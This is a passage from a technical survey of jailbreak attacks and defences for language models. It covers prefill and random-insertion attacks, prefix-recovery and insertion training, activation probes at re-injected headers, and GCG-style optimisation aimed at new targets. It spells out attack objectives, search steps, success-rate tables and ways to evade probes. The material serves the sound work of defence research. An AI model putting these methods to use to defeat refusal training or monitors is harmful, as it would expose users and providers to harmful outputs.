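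An attacker who already has a good harmful answer doesn't need another model to continue it, but one who doesn't could have a weak model write a 500-token opening and a stronger model supply the difficult parts. The opening may not need much substance. Zhang and colleagues give examples in which 100 to 200 tokens of generic harmful content were enough for Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) to continue at length. That model refused less than 25% of the time after 100-token openings, and between about 0% and 15% of the time after longer ones. The team calls Claude Sonnet 4 deeply aligned but doesn't show that Anthropic used prefix-recovery training, so these figures are better evidence about one commercial model than about the method.

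Researchers can also use deep prefills to study other attacks. An optimised prompt may get a model several hundred tokens into a harmful answer without any prefill, and a deep prefill tests whether the model can still stop and refuse at that point.

### Harmful text after a partial refusal

Lyu and colleagues (June 2026) introduced a random insertion attack, which cuts a refusal at a random point, adds the first tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The attacker needs the same control over the response as in a prefill attack, which is the special case where the cut comes before the first word. Against ordinary Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024), the attack had an ASR above 75%, and as few as 10 harmful tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer.

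To test prefix-recovery training, the team used it to train its own version of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 256 requests that Qi and colleagues had released. Every harmful opening in the training data was exactly 50 tokens long. When the harmful text came at the start of the response, the ASR was 3.8% for 25 tokens, 9.0% for 50, 13.2% for 75 and 20.9% for 100. When the same amounts of harmful text followed a partial refusal, the ASR rose to 18.4%, 22.3%, 27.6% and 34.3%. Most of the attacks still failed, whereas a control model trained only on plain refusals had an ASR of at least 75% in every test.

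These figures don't contradict the original paper, and 20.9% is not a failed replication of its 4.5% at 40 tokens. Qi and colleagues trained on openings of varied length up to 100 tokens, twice the maximum in the later version. The later team also gave the safety and utility terms equal weight, and counted an attack as successful if no refusal phrase appeared in the next 50 tokens.

In the insertion test, the harmful text also sits deeper in the response because it follows a partial refusal. A 25-token span that follows 80 tokens of refusal ends at token 105, well beyond anything in the 50-token training. Lyu and colleagues report results by the length of the harmful span but not by its insertion point, so some of the gap between 3.8% and 18.4% may be an effect of depth. The scoring may also widen the gap. A model that has already written its refusal phrase before the cut might return to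 a warning or a suggestion of help without repeating the phrase, and the keyword search would then record a successful attack.

Even so, an attacker can exploit the gap whichever of these causes produced it. Shifting the harmful text by a few sentences raised the success rate almost fivefold at 25 tokens, without search or access to gradients.

### Openings in another style, language or format

There is little evidence on whether the training holds up against reworded openings. Qi and colleagues took all their training answers from one jailbroken Llama-2 model, so it is unclear whether the trained model responds to harmful content or to surface features that these answers share, such as an eager first sentence followed by numbered steps. Experiments could test this by keeping the request and the length fixed and changing one property of the opening at a time.

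The closest thing to such a test is changing which model wrote the openings. Qi and colleagues tested with openings from a jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the attack success rate stayed below 5%, so the trained model had not merely memorised the habits of the Llama-2 answers. The refusal rate of roughly 90% that Zhang and colleagues measured at 100 tokens supports the same conclusion, since a third model had written those openings. Neither team compared openings of the same length from the training source and from elsewhere, so the size of any effect is unknown.

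These changes are also mild. All the sources were chat models that had lost their safety training, and they probably answer similarly. The three teams did not set out to vary style, language or format. A harmful answer written as fiction, as code or in a language absent from the training examples could differ far more from those examples than one chat model's prose differs from another's. Random insertion is in a sense a change of format, because the response no longer begins with compliance, and its results are a reason to doubt that the good numbers would hold under other, untested changes.

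### Why recovery fades with depth

The most modest explanation is that the model recovers best from openings like those it trained on. Lyu and colleagues found some evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024), again trained on 50-token openings. Its prefill ASR rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75, so most of the increase came just past the trained length. The ASR rose less sharply over the same interval in the other two models, from 13.5% to 22.0% for Gemma-2-9B-IT and from 9.0% to 13.2% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

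Lyu and colleagues prove a theorem about why ordinary refusal training is shallow. Their point about tokens that the base model already predicts with near-certainty covered a single update, and the theorem extends it to a whole training run. The proof assumes that certain derivatives stay within fixed bounds and that training moves the model's parameters only a limited total distance. Each update then preserves enough of the near-certainty for the argument to apply to the next one, so the model's predictions at later positions stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

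Besides the gap between near-certainty and the measured probabilities of around 0.5, the theorem has several limits:

- It proves that late predictions barely move, but takes for granted that training succeeds in changing the early ones.
- It covers plain gradient descent over a short total distance, while the team's own experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate optimiser, for ten passes through the data.
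- It applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. It doesn't apply to prefix-recovery training.

The last of these matters most here. In a prefix-recovery example, the base model gives a high probability to continuing the harmful answer and a low one to the first word of the refusal. The premise of near-certainty therefore fails at that word, and the correction there can be large however late it comes in the response. This helps explain why prefix-recovery training works, but not why recovery continues to fade beyond the trained length. The measurements behind the theorem do little to explain the fading, because the probability of continuing a harmful answer levelled off after the first few tokens, while Gemma's refusal rate was still falling somewhere between 100 and 500 tokens.

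*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025) argues that safety training is incomplete for the later part of a response because of token position. According to this account, early tokens get a stronger training signal because they influence every prediction that follows, while the signal for later tokens weakens as it passes through longer chains of dependence. The idea of longer chains seems less convincing for a transformer, the type of network behind these models, than for older networks that processed text one step at a time. In a transformer, the loss at token 500 passes through the same number of layers as the loss at token 5.

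The paper treats base-favoured tokens as a sign of unfinished learning. These are tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. After harmful openings, the team found about 45 of them at the earliest positions and 35 from position 15 on, compared with 30 and 25 for ordinary instructions. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. The team then ran the base and chat models side by side and, at every step, lowered the scores of these tokens in proportion to how much more the base model favoured them. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut prefill ASR from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most scores on general benchmarks changed by no more than two percentage points.

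The drop is large, but the openings in this experiment were only four tokens long, so it isn't direct evidence about how protection fades with openings of 100 or 500 tokens. The intervention was also blunt, raising the KL divergence from the base model from about 1.8 to 10 at early positions and from about 0.5 to 6 at late ones. The result shows that pushing a chat model's predictions far from the base model's can stop it from continuing a harmful answer, but not that a weak training signal at late positions made the model vulnerable.

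The two accounts imply different results for training on longer openings. If the problem is tokens that the model already predicts, a refusal placed after 1,000 harmful tokens should provide a strong correction, and recovery should extend to that depth. If the signal weakens with position, the benefit should shrink as the openings get longer. Varying only the trained length would help distinguish the two accounts. Lyu and colleagues kept the length at 50 tokens and left varying it for future work.

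Zhang and colleagues suggest that two training objectives conflict, because ordinary instruction-following rewards continuing smoothly from the preceding text, whereas prefix-recovery training rewards breaking off abruptly. In the original objective, the utility term has four times the weight of the recovery term, and all its examples continue smoothly. This explanation fits the team's finding that a short run of harmless fine-tuning removed most of Gemma's recovery. The conflict could also combine with the limited training range, so that the model would go back to continuing the text when an opening was longer than those it had been trained to break off from.

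### Training on inserted text

Lyu and colleagues answered their own attack by training on insertions. For each harmful request, the procedure cuts a refusal at 32 random points and adds 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each. It then gives every resulting partial response τ a score:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) - \max_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{|r'|}\log \pi(r' \mid \tau)$$

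Here $h_{\text{next}}$ is the next *T* tokens of the harmful answer, and $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of four stock refusal openings. The score is high when the current model is likely to continue the harmful answer and unlikely to restart a refusal. The procedure picks the highest-scoring of the 32 and trains the model to produce the refusal from there. The choice changes as the model changes during training. The approach borrows from adversarial training of image classifiers.

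The table gives ASRs by the number of harmful tokens. Both kinds of training used 50-token spans, and the Llama-2 figures are means of three runs.

| Model (release year) | Training | Attack | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Prefix recovery | Insertion | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Insertion | Insertion | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
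| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Prefix recovery | Prefill | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Insertion | Prefill | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Prefix recovery | Insertion | 18.3% | 23.7% | 27.8% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Insertion | Insertion | 1.9% | 2.5% | 6.4% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Prefix recovery | Prefill | 1.3% | 4.2% | 20.6% | 29.0% |
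| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Insertion | Prefill | 1.6% | 4.2% | 10.9% | 23.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | Prefix recovery | Insertion | 13.2% | 17.0% | 23.3% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | Insertion | Insertion | 0.3% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | Prefix recovery | Prefill | 7.1% | 13.5% | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | Insertion | Prefill | 13.8% | 18.1% | 27.1% | 29.2% |

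Insertion training did very well against insertion, the attack used in its training. The prefill results are more informative, because random points in a refusal would rarely fall before the first word. On Llama-2, the insertion-trained model resisted prefills nearly as well as the model trained on them. Prefix-recovery training transferred much less well to insertion, so insertion training seems to generalize better in this comparison.

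However, training against relocated text did not reliably improve resistance to longer prefills. Compared with prefix-recovery training, it roughly halved the ASR for Llama-3.1 at 75 tokens, made little difference for Llama-2, and raised the ASR for Gemma-2 at every length. All three insertion-trained models failed on more than a fifth of requests after a 100-token prefill.

### Checking the response partway through

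Zhang and colleagues changed the software that runs the model, not the model's weights. Chat models receive conversations in a template whose special tokens mark who is speaking. The tokens immediately before each response are called the assistant header. In refusal training, the refusal nearly always comes directly after this header, so the team reasoned that the header tokens might trigger a refusal wherever they appear.

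Their defence has two versions. One, re-injection, requires no training. At regular intervals, the software pauses the response, copies the text so far and adds the assistant header to the copy. The model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the real response with it. Otherwise, the software discards the copy and the real response continues.

The probe version doesn't generate the extra text. The software still adds the header to a copy, but only reads the model's activations at one header token. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, uses those activations to label the response harmful or harmless. The team trained it on about 600,000 snapshots of partial responses, taken every 25 tokens up to 500.

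The next table shows refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B-IT after 500 harmful tokens. The last two rows cover separate filter models from Meta and IBM, which read the whole exchange.

| Defence | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefix-recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Re-injected header | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
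| Header with probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The probe stayed near 100% on every open model the team tested, at lengths up to 2,500 tokens. It flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. But the probe is a filter, so the fairest comparison is with other filters, and Granite Guardian came close to it. The probe's clearest advantage is speed. A check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of response length, because the model had already done most of the computation. A separate filter model took up to about 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token response.

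The experiments also suggest where recovery fails. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations at the added header separated harmful from harmless responses better as the responses got longer, while activations at the last ordinary token did not. A model can evidently become less likely to refuse even as the harmful content becomes easier to detect in its activations. If the same holds after prefix-recovery training, recovery fades because the model's output doesn't use information that is still present in its activations. The team also traced a few refusal-related features in Gemma-2 and found them nearly inactive during a harmful answer but active at the added header. However, they traced these features on only one prompt, and the tool for reading them came from the base model.

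The probe's near-perfect score calls for some caution. The harmful snapshots in its training data came from a jailbroken GPT model, apparently the same one that wrote the test openings, while the harmless snapshots came from two public collections of conversations. The probe could therefore have scored well partly by recognising one model's style. Zhang and colleagues describe their benchmarks as out of distribution, which is true of the requests but apparently not of the model that wrote the openings. Style can't fully explain the results, though, because the probe also caught harmful answers that the protected models had written themselves in response to jailbreak prompts, and the re-injection version worked without any training data.

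### Did either reply face an informed attacker?

Neither paper reports testing its defence against an attack redesigned to defeat it. Lyu and colleagues ran GCG and three attacks that rewrite prompts (PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN) on their insertion-trained Llama-2, using HarmBench's default settings. The highest ASR was 2.5%, for GCG, down from 34.5% on the original model. However, GCG targets a compliant opening by default, and this model had learned to recover from harmful text. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an optimiser could instead target a point inside a refusal, but they didn't test this.

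Their evaluation also places the harmful text at random, although their training procedure already includes a way to find the most damaging of 32 insertion points. An attacker who can prefill responses can try a few dozen positions and keep the best one, so the 2.7% to 5.9% in the table is only a lower bound for such an attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested their checks against the same four prompt attacks. The probe reduced the average ASR on AdvBench from 76.5% to 2.0% for Gemma-2-9B-IT and from 47.0% to 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Those attacks look for a prompt that produces a harmful answer. An attacker who knew about the probe would look for a prompt that also keeps the activations at the header on the harmless side of the classifier's boundary. The classifier is linear, so anyone with the weights could compute gradients for both goals together. The experiments don't show whether one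 prompt could meet both goals, or how much harmful detail the answer would lose.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can switch the checks off, and they recommend the method for models on a provider's servers. Insertion training, by contrast, changes the weights, so it stays in place when somebody downloads the model, at least until they fine-tune it.

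## Optimisation attacks given a new target

A prefix-recovery model can produce the compliant opening that GCG searches for and still refuse, so a low GCG score may mean that the model is robust or only that GCG was optimising for an unsuitable target. An attacker who knows about the training can keep the search method and change what it optimises. This has greatly raised attack success rates (ASRs) on ordinary chat models and one circuit-breaker model. There is less evidence on prefix-recovery models, and the results differ between Llama-2 and Gemma-2.

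### How GCG searches for a suffix

The attacker needs the model's weights, a harmful request *x* and a fixed opening *y\**, usually a sentence that agrees to help and restates the request. GCG looks for a suffix *s* that minimises the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$L(s) = -\log \pi(y^{*} \mid x, s) = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log \pi(y^{*}_t \mid x, s, y^{*}_{<t})$$

Here *m* is the number of tokens in the opening. A loss of zero would mean that the model was certain to begin with exactly those words. The search works like this:

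1. Start with a suffix of placeholder tokens.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the suffix. At each position, this estimates how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary replaced the current one.
3. Make many copies of the suffix, each with one token swapped for a replacement that the gradient favours.
4. Run the model on every copy, compute the actual loss and keep the copy with the lowest.
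5. Repeat from step 2 until the model produces the opening or the budget runs out.

Step 4 takes a lot of compute, but the gradient alone isn't reliable enough because it describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping one token for another is a large change. Even the best copy can have a higher loss than the suffix it came from, so the loss doesn't fall steadily.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, describe a version of the optimisation attack that stops as soon as the model's most likely output is the target. Against a prefix-recovery model, the search would end just as the model's extra training starts to take effect.

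### When a likely opening leads nowhere

Let *h* be a complete harmful response that begins with *y\**. Its probability is the product of two factors:

$$\pi(h \mid x, s) = \pi(y^{*} \mid x, s)\;\pi(h_{>m} \mid x, s, y^{*})$$

GCG optimises only the probability that the model opens with a compliant prefix. This is usually enough to make a shallowly aligned model produce harmful content. Prefix-recovery training lowers the probability that the model continues with harmful content after such a prefix, and GCG does not measure that probability.

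A toy calculation shows how much less likely a complete harmful response can be than its opening. Suppose that the response needs 200 more tokens after the opening, and that the model has the same chance *q* of breaking off into a refusal at each of them. If the opening has probability *p*, the complete response has probability $p(1-q)^{200}$. The numbers below are invented.

| Prompt | Opening (*p*) | Breaking off, per token (*q*) | Complete harmful response | GCG's loss |
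|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 2% | 1% | 0.27% | 3.91 |
| Suffix A | 60% | 3% | 0.14% | 0.51 |
| Suffix B | 5% | 0.1% | 4.1% | 3.00 |

Suffix A makes the opening thirty times as likely but the complete response about half as likely. GCG would still select suffix A over suffix B, even though B makes the complete response about thirty times as likely as A does.

Something like suffix A occurs in practice. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example in which GCG raised the probability of the opening above 60% on Gemma-1.1-7B (2024), but the model then finished the response harmlessly.

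Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) measured the problem more systematically in *AdvPrefix*. They ran 800 GCG attacks on four chat models and labelled the responses by hand, counting a response as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. Roughly 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks that reached a lower loss produced fewer direct refusals, but their failure rate stayed above 80% because more of the responses stopped early or became useless, for example by turning sarcastic.

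A better optimiser would not have helped much. When Zhu and colleagues prefilled the opening, equivalent to a loss of zero, the direct refusals disappeared but the success rate still did not rise much. Under GCG, Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) usually refused outright, whereas Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) almost always began with the target opening and then gave an incomplete or useless answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers of the newer models had used some form of deeper alignment, but they infer this only from the models' behaviour.

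### Choosing something else to optimise

The smallest change is to pick a more natural opening. Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) seldom begins a response with "Sure" but often begins with "Here", and Zhu and colleagues got lower losses and higher ASRs on it by changing only the target's first words to match. A longer opening can also help, since a model that has written more of a harmful answer is more likely to finish it. But each extra token adds a term to the loss, so long openings are harder to elicit. A target of more than 100 tokens would fall outside the range that Qi and colleagues' prefix-recovery model was trained on, but finding a prompt that makes the model write that many specified tokens could be very hard.

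The attacker can also choose targets according to what the model itself tends to write. Zhu and colleagues collected candidate openings from chat models whose safety training other people had removed, and used the attacked model to steer the wording towards its own style. They then ranked the candidates by two measures: how often the attacked model went on to give a harmful answer after a prefill, and how likely the opening was before any optimisation. Their objective can accept any of several openings $y_1, \dots, y_J$:

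$$-\log \sum_{j=1}^{J} \pi(y_j \mid x, s)$$

A longer suffix helped more when the attack had a suitable target. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, doubling the suffix length raised the ASR only from 12.8% to 16.4% with the old opening, but from 54.6% to 69.7% with a single model-specific opening. The team used its own judge both to select openings and to score the attacks, which could favour the new method, but it reports similar relative gains under three other judges.

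Another possibility is to penalise recovery directly. For a harmful opening $h_{\le m}$ and a typical refusal *r*, the attacker would minimise

$$-\log \pi(h_{\le m} \mid x, s) + \lambda \log \pi(r \mid x, s, h_{\le m})$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term makes the opening likely, and the second makes a refusal after it unlikely. Prefix-recovery training raises the probability of exactly that refusal, so the penalty works directly against it. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier attacks that used refusals or harmless answers as negative examples, and the designers of backtracking penalised their own reset token in a similar way.

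The penalty has two weaknesses. The model may recover in words that the attacker did not include. The second term also has no lower limit, so the optimiser can keep improving its score by making one already improbable refusal even less probable.

### Rewarding the whole response

Geisler and colleagues did away with the need for a correct opening. Their attack samples complete responses, has a judge score them for harmfulness, and looks for the suffix with the highest expected score:

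$$\max_{s}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x, s)}\big[R(x, y)\big]$$

The reward $R(x,y)$ lies between 0 and 1. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, the expected reward is the probability that the model gives a harmful response, so a suffix with a higher expected reward is by definition a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues asked for this property in a good attack objective, and a fixed target opening lacks it.

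The difficulty is computing a gradient, because the model's choice of tokens is a discrete step between the suffix and the judge. The team used REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method from 1992, which rests on this identity:

$$\nabla_s\, \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla_s \log \pi(y \mid x, s)\big]$$

The right-hand side can be computed from only the judge's scores and gradients of log-probabilities, which GCG already computes. At each step, the attack estimates it from up to four responses: one that starts with the usual opening, a random sample, the model's most likely response and the most likely harmful response found so far. It compares each response's score with the average of the others, making the response more likely if it scores above that average and less likely if it scores below. GCG then swaps tokens much as before, using the new loss.

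In one run on Llama-3-8B, a random sample turned harmful at step 7, and the most likely response turned harmful at step 17. After that, the usual opening became less likely again while the random samples became more harmful. Some successful responses began with a refusal and then supplied the answer. A search for a compliant opening would be unlikely to find such responses.

The next table compares the fixed opening with the two new objectives. In the *AdvPrefix* rows, GCG wrote the whole prompt instead of a suffix. The two papers used different requests and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

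| New objective | Model (release year) | ASR, fixed opening | ASR, new objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-specific opening (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | 42.1% | 72.6% |
| Model-specific opening (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (2024) | 14.1% | 79.5% |
| Model-specific opening (Zhu and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | 47.0% | 58.9% |
| Model-specific opening (Zhu and colleagues) | Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | 7.4% | 51.2% |
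| Whole-response reward (Geisler and colleagues) | Llama-2-7B (2023) | 32% | 56% |
| Whole-response reward (Geisler and colleagues) | Gemma-1.1-7B (2024) | 63% | 87% |
| Whole-response reward (Geisler and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B (2024) | 35% | 73% |
| Whole-response reward (Geisler and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers (2024) | 2% | 23% |

The paper's abstract reports that the attack's success rate against circuit breakers rose from 2% to 50%, but on all 200 HarmBench requests in the test it rose only to 23%. The 50% comes from a second experiment, in which the attack's target was the most harmful response it had obtained from the undefended Llama-3-8B, instead of the usual opening. This was possible only for requests on which the attack had already beaten the undefended model. If those were the 73% in the table, half of them would be about 37% of all requests. Even 23% shows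 that GCG's original 2% was a poor measure of the defence's strength. The 23% was itself a loose lower bound on how often the defence can be beaten, since Nasr and colleagues later reached 100%.

Some of the recorded successes are also doubtful. Geisler and colleagues note that the circuit-breaker model often began to stutter late in a response, which could spoil an answer that the judge had marked as harmful. Their GCG experiments also used the same HarmBench judge as both the reward and the final scorer, so the attack could have exploited the judge's mistakes. In Zhu and colleagues' hand-labelled data, existing judges overestimated success, reporting nearly 40% for attacks on Gemma-2 when the true figure was about 10%.

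Exploiting the judge can't account for all of the gain. Geisler and colleagues also used the new reward in projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that optimises a continuous version of the prompt and converts it to tokens. They computed the reward with one HarmBench judge and scored the results with another. The attack success rate rose from 54% to 84% on Gemma-1.1-7B and from 57% to 69% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 17% to 22% on Llama-2-7B.

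On Llama-3-8B, the attacks with the new reward did better than ordinary GCG at most running times, even when GCG ran for ten times its usual number of steps. GCG's weaker results were therefore not simply due to a lack of time.

### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can see output probabilities but not the weights can search by trial and error instead of using gradients. The best-known example, a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make a compliant first word more likely. According to Geisler and colleagues, it also uses prompt templates, which may be specific to the model, restarts the search, and starts some searches from suffixes that worked on other requests.

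Those additions make the attack adaptive in one sense, because they tailor the prompt to the model. But its numerical target, the probability of the response's first word, is still about as shallow as a target can be. A model trained to recover from a harmful prefix could give that word with high probability and refuse a sentence later, unless the template also kept it from recovering.

Random token swaps work much better when a suitable objective is used to select among them. On Llama-3-8B, Geisler and colleagues swapped tokens at random and used their whole-response objective only to choose among the results. This beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, even though GCG used gradients to guide its swaps. They also got good results with GCG's original gradient when they used the new objective to make the final choice. For this model at least, the selection objective mattered more than the method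 of generating candidates. Keeping the weights secret would therefore offer limited protection if a service still revealed enough probabilities to score whole responses.

### Following a defence through its training

An optimisation attack can fail even with a good target if its search gets stuck. Yang and colleagues studied that problem in prompt injection. In their main test, the hidden instruction told the model to print a particular word, and the attack succeeded if the response began with that word. Because this fixed target was all the attacker wanted, an unsuitable target could not explain a low attack success rate (ASR).

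Checkpoint-GCG uses the intermediate versions of a model that a developer saves during fine-tuning. Training moves the weights from $\theta_0$, the undefended model, to $\theta_C$, the defended one. The attack first finds a suffix that works on an early version, where the defence is still weak. It then uses that suffix as the starting point for attacking the next version, and repeats this until it reaches $\theta_C$. Neighbouring versions have similar weights, so a suffix that works on one is probably close to a suffix that works on the next. Ordinary GCG starts from placeholder tokens and does its whole search on the final model.

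The team tested StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the accompanying data, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. Attacks on the final models had often had success rates near zero, but using the checkpoints raised the rate to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign. Using checkpoints also raised the success rate of BEAST, another optimisation attack, from 0% to 80% in one comparison.

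Checkpoint-GCG assumes much more knowledge than GCG. The attacker needs the intermediate weights, which outsiders rarely see, and the full prompt, including the developer's instructions. Yang and colleagues therefore present it as an audit for developers to run before release. They argue that the weaknesses are real because attackers with less access can exploit them too. An attacker with only the original and defended weights can approximate the intermediate ones by interpolating between the two, and suffixes found on one model can also work on a separately defended one.

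An attacker of an open-weight prefix-recovery model would often be in that position, since the original chat model is usually public too. But following the training history would not fix a badly chosen target. If the target is the usual compliant opening, Checkpoint-GCG might only get better at eliciting openings that the model then abandons.

### Direct tests on prefix-recovery models

Qi and colleagues ran GCG on their own prefix-recovery version of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They optimised the suffix afresh on the trained model but kept the old objective. Because GCG sometimes fails to converge, they ran it ten times on each model and averaged the three best runs. On HEx-PHI the ASR fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, a smaller drop than on AdvBench in the table of original results. Choosing the best runs makes this a fairer test than a single attempt, but each suffix had to work on many requests at once,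 which is harder than finding one suffix per request.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed checking responses partway through, used GCG and three attacks that write readable prompts to test two models given prefix-recovery training. AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm. PAIR has a second language model revise a prompt repeatedly, and TAP extends this to a branching search that drops weak candidates. The table gives each attack's success rate on these models and on the originals.

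| Model (release year) | Attack | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, trained | JailbreakBench, original | JailbreakBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | GCG | 72% | 34% | 68% | 29% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | AutoDAN | 58% | 2% | 52% | 8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | PAIR | 18% | 6% | 19% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | TAP | 40% | 6% | 37% | 13% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | GCG | 56% | 18% | 55% | 26% |
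| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | AutoDAN | 92% | 94% | 76% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | PAIR | 70% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT (2024) | TAP | 88% | 78% | 90% | 81% |

On Llama-2, the training helped against every attack. On Gemma-2, it helped a lot against GCG, a little against PAIR and TAP, and not at all against AutoDAN. The AdvBench test had only 50 requests, so the difference between 92% and 94% is a single request and doesn't mean the training made Gemma-2 weaker. JailbreakBench, with 100 requests, shows no change either.

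The Gemma-2 results suggest that an unsuitable target may not fully explain a low GCG score. AutoDAN also tries to make a fixed compliant opening likely, yet it succeeded about five times as often as GCG on the trained model. This may be because AutoDAN's readable prompts can put the request in a setting where a harmful answer seems appropriate throughout, whereas GCG's strings of odd tokens may do little beyond forcing the first sentence. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for AutoDAN's sharp drop in success on Llama-2. They found that prefix-recovery training made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests, so part of its improvement may come from greater general caution.

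If the scoring was sound, an attacker who can try all four methods would succeed against Gemma-2 on AdvBench at least 94% of the time, which is well above the 62.5% average that the paper also reports. The paper counts an attack as successful if no refusal appears at any of its periodic checks. That rule was meant for defences that make such checks, and the paper doesn't explain how it was applied to models without them. It also doesn't say whether the team optimised the prompts again on the trained models or reused prompts from the originals. Reuse would make Llama-2's low rates less impressive, but it would hardly change the conclusion for Gemma-2, where the attack succeeded almost every time.

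Neither team changed GCG's target, so these experiments test prefix-recovery training against general-purpose attacks. The gains from model-specific openings were measured on ordinary chat models, and the whole-response results on ordinary models and circuit breakers. It is plausible to infer that both would extend to prefix-recovery models, because recovery already weakens when the harmful text is longer or in a different place, and both objectives can lead the search towards openings that the training did not cover. The size of the effect is much harder to guess, because a prefix-recovery model has learned to refuse at many points in a response, so even an attack with a suitable reward may rarely sample a harmful answer to learn from.

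Qi and colleagues also sampled responses to each request under many decoding settings, such as different degrees of randomness, and counted the most harmful one. They judged whole responses but didn't optimise the prompt. Prefix-recovery training cut the ASR from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct, another set of harmful requests. The trained model therefore gave far fewer complete harmful answers to ordinary prompts, however those answers began. Researchers could test whether this holds for optimised prompts by running the whole-response attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after the training, with the same judge and budget. The ordinary model's result, 56%, would be the natural baseline.

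## Attacks on models trained to backtrack

After prefix-recovery training, a model follows a harmful opening with a refusal, but the opening stays in the response. Backtracking removes the opening if the model emits a special reset token and the surrounding software acts on it. An attacker can therefore try to suppress the token as well as elicit harmful text. The paper that introduced the reset token describes an attack that does both. Its figures also show that some of the text users receive after a reset is harmful, a weakness that the attack didn't target.

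### Training a model to reset

Zhang and colleagues (a team at Meta and Carnegie Mellon, not the one behind *Any-Depth Alignment*) started from the base versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, both released in 2024. Each safety example has a request *x*, a safe response $y^+$ and an unsafe response $y^-$. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks random cuts of the unsafe response until it finds one, *u*, that is already recognisably unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning then minimises the average of

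$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{RESET}, y^{+} \mid x, u) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)$$

The first term trains the model to reset after *u* and start again safely, and the second trains it to answer safely from the beginning. As in prefix-recovery training, the loss excludes the harmful tokens.

After this stage alone, Gemma reset on only 2.4% of the team's safety prompts and Llama on 0.2%. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO) on two types of pair. In the first, the preferred response is *u* followed by a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected response is the full unsafe one. In the second, the preferred response is safe and uninterrupted, and the rejected response stops, resets and turns unsafe. DPO compares the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, and in the first type both begin with *u*, so the probability of *u* cancels out. The model therefore learns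 what to do after an unsafe opening without learning to produce one. After DPO, Gemma reset on 60.6% of the safety prompts and Llama on 49.9%.

Many of those resets were unnecessary. In one published example, the model declines a request, resets, and declines again more formally. No training pair penalises resetting from one safe response to another. The models almost never reset outside the safety tests.

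The user never sees the unsafe text, but it stays in the model's context and may help the model write a safer second response. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first visible token, and the system produced about 12% less useful output per second.

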